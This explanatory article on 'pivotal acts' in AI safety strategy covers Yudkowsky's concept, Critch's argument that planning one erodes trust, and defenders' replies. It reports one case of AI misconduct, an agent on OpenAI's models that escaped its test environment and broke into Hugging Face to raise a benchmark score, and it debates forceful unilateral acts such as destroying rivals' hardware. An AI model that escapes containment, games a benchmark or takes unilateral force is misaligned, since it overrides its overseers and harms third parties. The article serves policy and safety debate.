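# Loss of trust in AI safety actors after an exposed pivotal act

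## What a pivotal act is and how one could be exposed

In writing about AI safety, a pivotal act is one large action by a single actor, meant to move humanity off a path to AI catastrophe for good. The usual example is a company that builds a very powerful AI and uses it to shut down every rival project, so that nobody else can build an AI that kills everyone. Critics argue that a company or research group caught planning such an act, or failing at one, would lose the trust of governments, competitors and its own employees, as would other people working on AI safety. The cooperative alternatives are company agreements, regulation and treaties, which all need some of that trust. Defenders answer that a world with many careless AI developers will not last long enough for anyone's reputation to matter.

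Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Its leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI around the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment in systems smarter than people. Many experts expect such systems within a few years, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says this open research problem may take longer than that to solve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to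 keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe. Ending that period was central to the strategic thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-run future, humanity needs a stable stretch of time to work out what it wants, because people make irreversible decisions badly under threat. The acute risk period therefore has to end first. MIRI thought ending it would take new technology, and that the most likely source was an AGI carrying out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Somebody would therefore have to build an aligned AGI with the minimum capabilities for those tasks, and would need a large enough lead over competitors to spend time on safety.

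MIRI called such a builder an "operationally adequate project". Its criteria included strong operational security, closed research, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI did not believe any existing project met them all. It left open whether a small startup or a large multinational collaboration would develop AGI, so the "single actor" in a pivotal act could in principle be a coalition, though it would still have to keep its research secret.

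### The term and its drift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, coined the term. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a 2015 entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The horizon is so long because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. He also made it a "guarded" term, meaning that its users deliberately keep it narrow. Curing cancer does not count, because it would not change the danger from AI. Nor does a paper on robotic cars and unemployment, even if its writer can argue that unemployment would slow growth, which would make nations hostile and lead to an AI arms race.

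Arbital illustrates pivotal acts with a deck of cards. Someone keeps dealing until an ace, which represents a superintelligence, turns up. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. If a card only raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, it is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before.

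At first "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers found that they had no precise word for good events alone, and in late 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the entry narrowed the term to those. Around the same time the term spread, helped by a series of published conversations between MIRI staff and other researchers, and people began to use it more loosely. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people now used it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay does qualify if whoever causes it also has a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting win. The AISafety.info entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* says the term is typically used in a looser sense, for a unilateral action meant to cut the risk from AI significantly, usually by slowing progress or limiting who can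 build dangerous systems. Even an attack by humans on a single lab might count in that sense, but not in Yudkowsky's, because he had in mind acts that use powerful AI.

The loose sense matters more for trust than the strict one, because people fear acts that disable other people's projects. A company whose hardware is attacked will not care much whether the attacker meant to shape the next billion years or only the next three. Arbital's definition does not mention force or acting against anyone's will, and its list of candidates includes enhancing human intelligence and running uploaded human researchers at high speed, neither of which requires interfering with a competitor.

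### Why the act would have to be powerful

Yudkowsky (2022) claimed in *AGI Ruin* that there is no modest, inoffensive pivotal act, the kind that would do little damage to trust. Because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, he expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. If the leaders all hold back, they only delay the point at which somebody less careful gains that ability, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. Building an AI too weak to hurt anyone doesn't help either, since a rival builds a stronger one months later. On this view, the leader has to use its AGI for a single, very large act that stops everybody else.

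He then argued that nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop all rivals. He reasoned that people who want to end the danger face opponents who are roughly as capable as they are and do not want them to succeed. If unaided humans could win that contest, they could do it today, and they cannot. They therefore need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out themselves, and such an AI is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it.

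Yudkowsky's argument is not a proof, since it relies on the failure of people in his community to name a counterexample and on the plausible idea that large effects require a lot of power. It also assumes that the other developers stay opposed to a halt. If enough of them, or their governments, came to want one, much less power would be needed. Trust matters to this assumption because a known plan to overpower the other developers could harden the opposition that made the plan seem necessary.

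Yudkowsky illustrated the scale of a pivotal act with the example "burn all GPUs", meaning the graphics processing units on which developers train and run AI. He called this a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. He chose it because every real candidate he knew of was outside the range of politically acceptable discussion, and if someone objected to this one, he could truthfully say he did not advocate it. The example's main use is to test proposed alignment methods by asking whether they could align a system capable of something that large. In his view, many clever proposals fail this test immediately.

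His standard for success was low. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, although he thought a developer who got that far could probably reduce that chance to under 5% with slightly more effort. He was showing how far current methods fall short, and reading the passage as a policy would be unfair. Still, anyone who learned of a real plan would also learn that someone else had decided how much risk they would face.

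Some researchers reject thinking in terms of pivotal acts altogether. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one of them argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of the term replied that AGI has no precedent, and that people who rely on a rule of thumb about complex systems get no warning when they reach an exception. The critic answered that in a nuclear power plant, a heroic intervention can sometimes avert a disaster, but most of the safety comes from layers of defence spread through the system.

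Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted the claim that no weak pivotal act exists and took it as a reason why no single actor should plan a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many states, companies and people each do part of the work of bringing about the same change. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with equipment that can shut down any infrastructure that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would design, build and install it separately. If one institution imposed it alone, that would be a pivotal act.

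Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would control the equipment, and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. These are fair questions, and they make the difference between an act and a process partly a matter of consent. If most states force a process on the rest, the rest will see it as much like an act. Current cooperative proposals try to address this with negotiated terms. Under one from July 2026, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". MIRI has also come to support a treaty like the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

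### What others could discover, and who they are

Exposure happens when others learn of a plan, of preparations or of a failed attempt, or come to believe in one. People can most easily form a false belief about an intention, so an organisation can lose trust over one it never had. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* reports that at least two readers took MIRI's 2017 list of steps for its own organisational plan. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, and MIRI was not trying to develop AGI at all. Critch was similarly unsure whether Yudkowsky meant the GPU example as advice to AGI developers to burn other people's chips, and thought one could certainly read the passage that way.

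Preparations are harder to see and interpret. MIRI lists tight security and closed research among the things an adequate project needs, but a company that only fears theft of its models would adopt both too. Outsiders who find such measures will probably judge them by what they already believe about the company's aims.

A failed attempt leaves much less room for interpretation. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. Failure also puts the actor in the worst position, because the acute risk period continues, its rivals remain, and it needs the agreements and regulation that it has just given everyone a reason to refuse. A successful act would, if its advocates are right, end that period whatever anyone thought of it.

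Staff are usually the first to notice a pivotal act, and they can quit and speak publicly. Axios reported that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, and said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Their complaint was about racing, not a pivotal act, but it shows that people inside these companies will publicly criticize them over safety. Executives can also come to distrust their staff. Critch pointed out that an executive who employs developers willing to violate other firms' property for the greater good has to wonder when they will do it to their own employer.

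Rival companies are the likely targets, and they can stop cooperating on safety or prepare to defend themselves. The home government can investigate, prosecute or take control, and its reaction would depend on what it fears most. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not. Officials who agree might treat an attack on domestic AI projects as an attack on the country's position. Foreign governments have an even stronger motive to react. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that states that believe AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage have an incentive to go to war to keep it from an adversary, and they may not care whether the owner is a company or a government.

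Assurances that the AI is aligned may not calm the public, because an aligned AGI does what the people in charge of it want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people with a near-monopoly on such a system could hold far more power than any present technology gives, and could use it to take control covertly.

These audiences could lose trust to different degrees and at different times. An act aimed only at foreign projects might do little damage to trust in the actor at home but a great deal abroad. Most of a company's staff might quit over a leaked memo before any government took an interest.

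No AI-enabled attempt at a pivotal act is publicly known. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful AGI lab was oriented towards carrying one out, at least not on its own, and *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* also says the labs are apparently not aiming for one. Both are judgements from outside, and a group with such a plan would have good reason to hide it. Nobody has therefore observed how any of these audiences react to the exposure of a real attempt, so the evidence has to come from reasoning, formal models and comparable events. The usefulness of a comparison depends on how similar the cases are in whether the actor meant the harm, whether it claimed to act for everyone's safety, what came to light and to whom.

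The closest public event to an exposed pivotal act is a poor match for one. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes how, in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get a better benchmark score. The agent did intrude on another company's systems, but no one at OpenAI had set out to stop a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, which the target of a deliberate attack would be unlikely to do.

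## The case that planning a pivotal act destroys trust before anyone acts

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, posted in April 2022, Critch argued that planning a pivotal act harms an organisation as soon as it adopts the plan, even if no one ever attempts the act. The harm comes through the organisation's hiring, its dealings with other institutions and the behaviour of its rivals. In a second post that June, he added that this harm alone might outweigh the benefit of the act, or prevent it from happening.

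Critch's argument covers fewer acts than Arbital's definition. He was answering people who want a company with an aligned AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, so his argument doesn't cover acts that force nobody to stop. By "force" he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. For example, a company might hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might have an AI generate mass media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to close "or else". The media campaign is a borderline case, because companies already lobby for rules that hurt their competitors and Critch wants AI companies to help with regulation.

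### Harms from the intention alone

Critch first argues that a company planning to shut down everyone else must hire staff who will take, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. He expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to work with them in good faith, until those institutions no longer want to cooperate. This can happen even if nobody leaks the plan, because outsiders are reacting to how the company's staff treat them.

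The same attitude then causes trouble inside the company. As the company grows, its staff no longer all know each other, and people move between it and other institutions, so an "us against the world" spirit becomes harder to maintain. Colleagues may suspect that a new hire who questions the company's views, or seems too concerned with outside politics, might betray the plan. Critch expects the team to get along badly and be hard to manage.

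If the team does end up with a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it and "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would then be hard to stop them from doing something rash that raises the risk of extinction. Even outsiders who fully believe in the company's good intentions therefore have a reason to fear it.

Critch argues that the plan also threatens rivals by creating a winner-takes-all contest, in which every other developer stands to lose its say over the future and the chance to apply its own ideas about safety. Rivals hear of the plan through staff turnover and other channels, and learn that the company is willing to violate their property rights. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds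 that they would fear the company destroying the world by mistake, which would make them desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. In both posts, Critch expects fear to make developers take more risks.

The racing and the fear arise only if rivals know of the plan or suspect it. Internal distrust and rashness could ruin a project even if the plan never leaked, but they arise only if the staff know of it. A company where only three executives knew of the plan and everyone else believed they were building products would therefore avoid most of these problems, but the scandal would be worse if the staff found out.

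Critch wrote partly to discourage jokes about pivotal acts, which could badly scare anyone who didn't recognise the exaggeration. At events, he had often met people who said that some AI lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but who told him when pressed that of course they didn't mean it. At least a dozen others had told him they were serious. They thought that AGI labs were bad, that shutting them down was the only moral thing to do, and that this would require force.

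These claims are predictions from general experience of organisations, and Critch presents them as such. He offers no case of a company that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. Armies and intelligence agencies hire people for adversarial work and often keep their discipline and their allies, so the hiring argument can't hold for every organisation. But they have a state's authority, which a private company planning to attack its competitors would lack.

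### The argument he rejects

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people, and he set it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons that destroy other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology that targets GPUs or drones that carry small electromagnetic pulse charges.

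Critch accepts the first two steps, though in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". He rejects the third and denies that it follows from the others. The group would have to act if it were the only party able to allow or forbid anything, but if the world as a whole has that ability, many others could act instead. Critch says the fallacy is assuming that the developer must do everything itself, which the argument gives no reason to believe.

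Critch's alternative starts before AGI exists. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch didn't want to leave the work to governments alone, and expected technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure. He objected to one company doing all the work and making all the judgement calls.

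A commenter on the post replied that people who make the argument aren't committing a fallacy. They picture a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations do not, and they are much more pessimistic than Critch about changing that. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The commenter is right about the logic, because the three steps do lead to the conclusion if one adds the premise that nobody else will act in time. Many defenders of pivotal acts believe that premise. Critch showed that the argument needs it but did not show that it is false.

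Critch came closer to arguing that it is false in *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*. He knew about 100 people who had tried to warn mainstream institutions about AI and been ignored or scoffed at. At least 30 had concluded that these institutions were ignorant and not to be trusted. Critch thought they were making the fundamental attribution error, which means attributing behaviour to fixed character when circumstances explain it better. AI is changing quickly, which makes the case for danger easier to make, so an institution that scoffed ten years ago might listen now. He also thought the old resentment was producing small groups that were highly adversarial towards the rest of the world, the attitude he expected a pivotal act project to recruit for. If he is right, some supporters of pivotal acts had stopped trusting institutions long before they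 gave those institutions any reason for distrust.

Commenters disagreed about whether this was an error. One thought the older generation had more experience of how hard it is to steer large institutions, and cited the handling of COVID-19. Another had found it easier than expected during the pandemic to get governments to listen and act a little more sensibly. The first commenter partly accepted that public discussion of AI could improve quickly, but thought changing what institutions do was much harder, as the climate movement had found.

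Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist about institutions, offers some newer evidence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he had once believed. This was a small change to a proposal, and Bessent's insistence in September that America could not pause points the other way. Still, it is an example of an outsider to government changing a policy by explaining the danger, which Critch said could happen.

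One commenter also challenged the second step of the argument, asking why a safe AGI couldn't protect people while other projects continued. The commenter suggested that it could help deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, help rivals reach compromises, or deter attacks by shutting down only those AIs that actively tried to harm many people, which would break fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance. The commenter later saw a major limitation. Because safety takes time and money, a less cautious project might overtake a safe one that came first.

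### Who should hold the off switch

Critch supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop tools for destroying AI hardware in emergencies, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is developing AGI unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse device that people could deploy quickly and widely. He supports the idea because a tool that disables only hardware does far less collateral damage than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He rejects Idea B, that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build the tools, though he suspects that the lower collateral damage is what draws well-meaning people to it.

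One of his reasons is the act itself, because invading other people's property to destroy their hardware is threatening no matter who does it. Having an AGI carry out the operation, or even prescribe it, adds the danger that the AGI is deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understands. His other reasons are the racing and fear that begin when a developer forms the intention to act. A developer is badly placed to hold the power to shut down other projects because it competes with them, and its competitors can't tell whether it would use that power to prevent a catastrophe or to win.

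A specific state or institution would have to hold any device on behalf of "humanity," but Critch doesn't say which. One of his two emergencies involves a nation that would presumably not consent to having its hardware destroyed. Idea A therefore moves the problem of trust from companies to whichever states or institutions hold the tools. This doesn't solve the problem, but it may be an improvement, since states already hold weapons under laws and treaties that others know.

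A small edit to the post shows that Critch's standard depended less on official approval than on how many of the people affected had agreed. He had originally written of supporting "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. A commenter objected that the word blurs together different complaints, such as that a thing doesn't work, that it is harmful and that an agency hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post and changed the passage to refer to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

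### Where Critch stops and others go on

In his two posts, Critch predicts that other institutions will pull away from a company planning a pivotal act and that its rivals will become frightened and reckless. He does not predict that a government would prosecute the company or take it over, that states would refuse to sign treaties because of the plan, or that the public would turn against AI safety researchers in general. He comes closest to discussing how states would react in the second post, where he says a process seems safer because of "the dynamics it would create between labs and militaries". He also notes there that a lab planning to burn all GPUs would need staff willing to violate state boundaries and property laws.

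Readers extended the argument to governments. The commenter who disliked the word "legitimate" stressed that if a private lab tried to stop everyone else from building AI, others would notice and get angry. Another reader had never understood what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, when every government on Earth would consider it an enemy. In a separate online discussion, a commenter predicted that a pivotal act would blindside almost everyone with influence over the world, destroy trust and increase conflict. Even if the act delayed AGI, the commenter thought it was more likely to raise the risk of extinction than lower it.

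These predictions all concern an act that somebody has tried or carried out, so applying them to a plan takes further steps. Before cracking down, a government would have to find the plan credible and see the company as a threat, though it might prefer to treat the company as an asset against foreign rivals. For a treaty to fail, foreign governments would have to hold the plan against the company's home state, or come to see slowing AI as a cover for somebody's bid for power. Critch offers no evidence on either point, but he does describe a fear of someone who will break other people's boundaries for the greater good, which could affect a state as well as a company.

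### Acts or processes

In the second post, Critch argues that a pivotal process is safer than an act because it can proceed piece by piece without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, because the participants don't keep raising alarm about a group that wants to change the world drastically on its own, and nobody has to fill a lab with developers who think like "villains", a word he took from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He asks readers to assume that his example, the AI immune system, would be enough to put humanity on a safe path. He also admits that a process requires solving many coordination problems, and does not claim that humanity will manage it.

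Critch later put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20% overall, and below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI (*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, 2023). He called the chance of an adequate effort small but worth pursuing. His figures imply that this chance is at least about 11%, and higher if regulation would not guarantee survival. He supported pausing work on superintelligence through agreements between people, companies and states. He also wrote that extinction is usually more likely when powerful people or institutions behave highly strategically than when they try to work well as part of society. Someone can therefore share much of the pessimism of those who favour pivotal acts and still oppose such acts.

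Part of the explanation is that he was less worried about a single out-of-control AI, which he gave a 15–25% chance of causing extinction, than about the combined effects of many AI systems that each obey their owners, which he gave about 50%. Those systems could cause extinction through pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. He believed that people's ability to work together on important problems was crucial to preventing extinction, so for him, damage to trust directly increases the danger. A defender of pivotal acts could answer that shutting down all other AGI projects would prevent those combined effects as well.

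Yudkowsky objected bluntly to the immune system, asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would operate the pulse emitters and monitor every computer, and whether it would use AI drones to kill political leaders who resisted. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary.

Other commenters found problems when they tried to work out the details. The system has to recognise a rogue AI, which nobody knows how to do. An inaccurate system would shut down the wrong computers if it fired quickly, or miss the AI it exists to stop if it fired slowly. Making it accurate probably means updating it constantly, and each update gives an attacker a way in. One commenter, who worked on hardware and software systems, asked whether an emitter system in the United States would fire a missile into China or Russia if it flagged a rogue AI there.

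Yudkowsky's 2026 position answers several of the questions he put to Critch. He wants a treaty that collects the specialised chips for large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with conventional airstrikes on a rogue data centre if diplomacy fails. He acknowledges that this invokes force, but denies that anyone knows it would take a worldwide tyranny. He notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons, yet for some decades countries greatly slowed their spread without one. His proposal looks much like a pivotal process with its details filled in. It is consistent with his earlier objection, which was that Critch's example was vague, not that states could never act together.

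He also now argues that people can learn the rules behind lawful force and avoid it, while violence from an unguessable list of sources frightens and offends them, with good reason. He was discussing attacks by individuals, not AI-enabled acts, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He thinks such attacks are futile because other companies would carry on. That objection would not apply to an act that stopped every project at once, but his point about fear would apply even more strongly, because nobody could have predicted or avoided it.

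Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and objected to considering nothing else. He gave four reasons:

- He guessed that something local and act-like would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting all GPUs.
- The problem is already so hard, and the workable paths so uncertain, that people shouldn't rule out any more of them.
- Talk of processes encourages plans with many steps and participants, which obscure the part that does the work and make flaws harder to spot.
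- Extra steps and participants also bring design by committee, and the delays could doom a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

As an example of a gentler act, he suggested using AGI to create fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AI progress around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

His second reason doesn't fully answer Critch's argument, because Critch claims that keeping this particular option open does harm. A company that holds a pivotal act in reserve gives its rivals something to fear even if it never carries out the act. Bensinger was more concerned with researchers than with companies, and worried that calling such plans villainous would stop people from discussing them honestly.

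Bensinger also questioned what Critch meant by "safer". A policy can make a bad outcome less likely to result from one's own actions, or less likely to happen at all. He argued that when the US Food and Drug Administration banned COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that tests might do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group learning how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so unnecessarily slowing the careful ones seemed suicidal to him. If his timing is right, this is a serious problem for Critch's proposal. But distrust also slows projects down, and a company whose partners have left and whose staff suspect each other may be no faster than a committee.

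Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the narrowing came from the idea of pivotal acts itself, which leads people to look for single powerful moves and overlook small changes that add up. His example was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. If it worked, and each year won over a fifth of the remaining developers, it would reach about two-thirds of all developers in five years. Yudkowsky would reply that one careless developer in the remaining third is enough to kill everyone. Kulveit would have to answer that many small shifts can change the conditions all developers work under, including the careless ones, and he did ask which shifts would together "move the equilibrium".

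He traced the dispute to two disagreements. The first is whether to expect history to change sharply or gradually. The second is whether to accept a gamble with a wide range of outcomes, which people who think catastrophe is nearly certain will do and those who are somewhat more hopeful will not. Bensinger rejected both descriptions of his view. He said the frequency of sharp changes is irrelevant if the only choices are a pivotal act and death, and he compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock rather than a desperate roll of the dice.

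Kulveit estimated a 2–5% chance that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution. Bensinger proposed that both sides encourage serious discussion of acts and processes, and said he would give processes the same 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if anything does. Neither estimated how much a known plan for an act would lower the chances of a process, although Wentworth had already asked for a comparison of the odds.

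## The case that the loss of trust is worth the risk

In the comments under Critch's first post, Wentworth accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause problems. He objected that Critch had listed those problems without comparing them to the difficulty of the alternative, getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. He wanted that comparison because he thought a team acting alone would have a much easier task and far better odds of success.

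Critch answered that Wentworth was weighing the act and ignoring the intention that comes before it. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of such an invasive act without causing fear and panic in other labs and institutions. Wentworth replied that he had allowed for these reactions and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", which far outweighed every other consideration.

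He didn't say how large he expected those reactions to be. His confidence seems to have come mostly from how hopeless he found the alternative. A treaty needs the agreement of every state that could host a dangerous project, while a pivotal act needs only one team. If ten states each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about one time in a thousand. Agreement could be far more likely than that because many states would join once others had, but the discovery of a plan to overpower everyone could make states less willing to follow each other.

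Other defenders in the thread pointed to the lives at stake. One wrote that it matters very little if a policy seems "a little odd" when the alternative is that everyone dies. They compared the developer to a fire department, which puts out an urgent fire first and asks for everyone's views later. The developer would only have to stop something from killing all humans in the near future, and could leave cancer and hunger for afterwards. Another defender imagined a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. They thought it was obviously right to release the virus without official approval, because approval would take a decade at best and many people would die in the meantime.

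Neither comparison deals with trust. A town gives its fire department authority in advance, and residents know roughly when firefighters may break down a door. The virus example assumes that the virus does what its makers say it does, but the people it infected would have only the makers' claim to rely on.

### The failure to ban gain-of-function research

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both doubted Critch's hope that demonstrations of AI capabilities would lead to regulation, and both cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Wentworth pointed out that the world had both ideas for regulating this research and frightening demonstrations of it, and still had not banned it. Yudkowsky called Critch's proposal for tools to destroy hardware in an emergency "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned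 first, which he said should be vastly simpler.

Wentworth thought AI would be a harder case than gain-of-function research. People know what a plague looks like and why it is frightening, while the central problems in AI are hard to notice. AI also has a giant economic incentive behind it, which gain-of-function research lacks.

Some commenters doubted the comparison was so one-sided. One argued that an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states themselves, whereas a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals. Another replied that COVID-19 had heavily strained the politics and economies of the United States and China. A third vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity specialists had not focused on a ban because they thought other measures would be easier. If that memory is right, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence about what governments would refuse, because few of the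 people best placed to ask for one had tried.

The example of gain-of-function research has also changed since 2022. Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that dangerous gain-of-function research "took 13 years to crack", and that movement finally came through an executive order from President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Governments can therefore act on such a risk after years of apparent deadlock, and a change of leadership can make them act quickly. But 13 years is far too long for Yudkowsky's purposes, because he expected rivals to catch up in about two. A restriction in one country would also not stop developers elsewhere.

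Virologists who had defended gain-of-function research were "completely sidelined" even before the order, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. A field can therefore lose influence while control of its work tightens. A defender of pivotal acts could conclude that exposure might help by frightening governments into restricting AI. One commenter similarly argued that a successful act would anger people at first but also prove to them that AI research is extremely dangerous. This argument works better for domestic rules than for treaties. A government can restrict companies it distrusts, but a treaty would also require foreign governments to believe that it was restricting those companies and not helping them win.

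Looking back on his comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose at least some credit as a forecaster, because over the past year the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities. He still did not expect a ban.

### When the gamble pays

A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let m be the chance that cooperation ends the acute risk period if nobody plans a pivotal act, and let m′ be the same chance after a plan is exposed. Let q be the chance that others discover the plan before the company acts, and u the chance that an undiscovered attempt works.

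The plan succeeds directly if it stays secret and then works, which has probability (1−q)u. In all other cases people learn of it, either through a leak or because the attempt fails, and cooperation then has to succeed despite the damage. With the plan, the total chance of success is

(1−q)u + [1−(1−q)u]m′

and the company should compare this with m.

Suppose that q is 0.6 and u is 0.1. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The chance of direct success is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. If cooperation has a 0.2 chance without the plan and a 0.05 chance after exposure, the total chance of success with the plan is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088. The plan therefore cuts the chance of success by more than half.

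Now suppose that cooperation had almost no chance from the start, so that m is 0.001, and that exposure destroys even that chance, so that m′ is 0. The plan then gives 0.04 against 0.001, which is 40 times better. The strongest argument for accepting the loss of trust is that, in a case like this, there was almost no chance of cooperation to lose. On these numbers, anyone who puts m below 4% should prefer the plan, however badly exposure would damage cooperation.

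When m is above 4%, the choice depends on how much exposure would damage the chance of cooperation. If exposure removes three-quarters of that chance, as in the first example, the two options are equal when m is about 5%. If it removes only a tenth, they are equal when m is about 29%. Someone who thinks governments would soon forget an exposed plan could therefore favour the plan even if they are fairly hopeful about cooperation.

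Wentworth's claim implies that his m, the chance of success through cooperation, is at most 1%, because "multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100 and no probability can exceed 1. Critch's 2023 figures imply a chance of at least about 11%. Bensinger was much closer to Wentworth. He thought that if anything saves the future, there is a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. Because their estimates differ this much, the two sides could agree about how much trust a plan would destroy and still disagree about whether to make one.

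The formula omits the direct harm of a failed attempt, such as starting a war or releasing a misaligned AI. The probability that an attempt goes undiscovered and fails is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If half of those failures destroyed the world, the total in the first example would fall only from 0.088 to 0.079, because cooperation had little chance after a failure anyway. The drop looks small because the formula counts only whether humanity gets through the acute risk period. It leaves out the years that people killed in a failed attempt might otherwise have lived, and it counts a success imposed by one company the same as one that many countries agreed to.

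Critics of pivotal acts also doubt that u is anywhere near 10%. The reader who asked what a team would do after melting the GPUs argued that governments would destroy the team and rebuild the factories unless its AI could defeat every military on Earth. The reader thought the team would probably also have to take over governments or persuade them to follow its agenda, which did not seem obviously easier than persuading them without the act. A defender suggested using AI-driven propaganda, or tiny machines that would be very hard to eradicate and would do little except destroy GPUs. The reader considered the propaganda just another way of taking over, and thought people would find a way around whatever definition of "GPU" the machines used.

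A commenter who had built hardware and software systems made a more practical objection. The act has to reach every rival, including offline computers, off-site backups and spare hardware in storage. The commenter compared this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which system they were attacking, yet by the best estimate the commenter knew of, they destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. More capable AI makes it easier to break into networks, but it does not help much with a chip in a warehouse. The commenter added that thinking of a solution had been less than 1% of the work on every system they had built, and the rest was making it function in the real world. If u were 1% rather than 10%, the plan's direct chance would fall to 0.4%. Cooperation would then be the better bet at any m above 0.4%, if exposure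 ruled out cooperation entirely.

### Acting only if the chance arises

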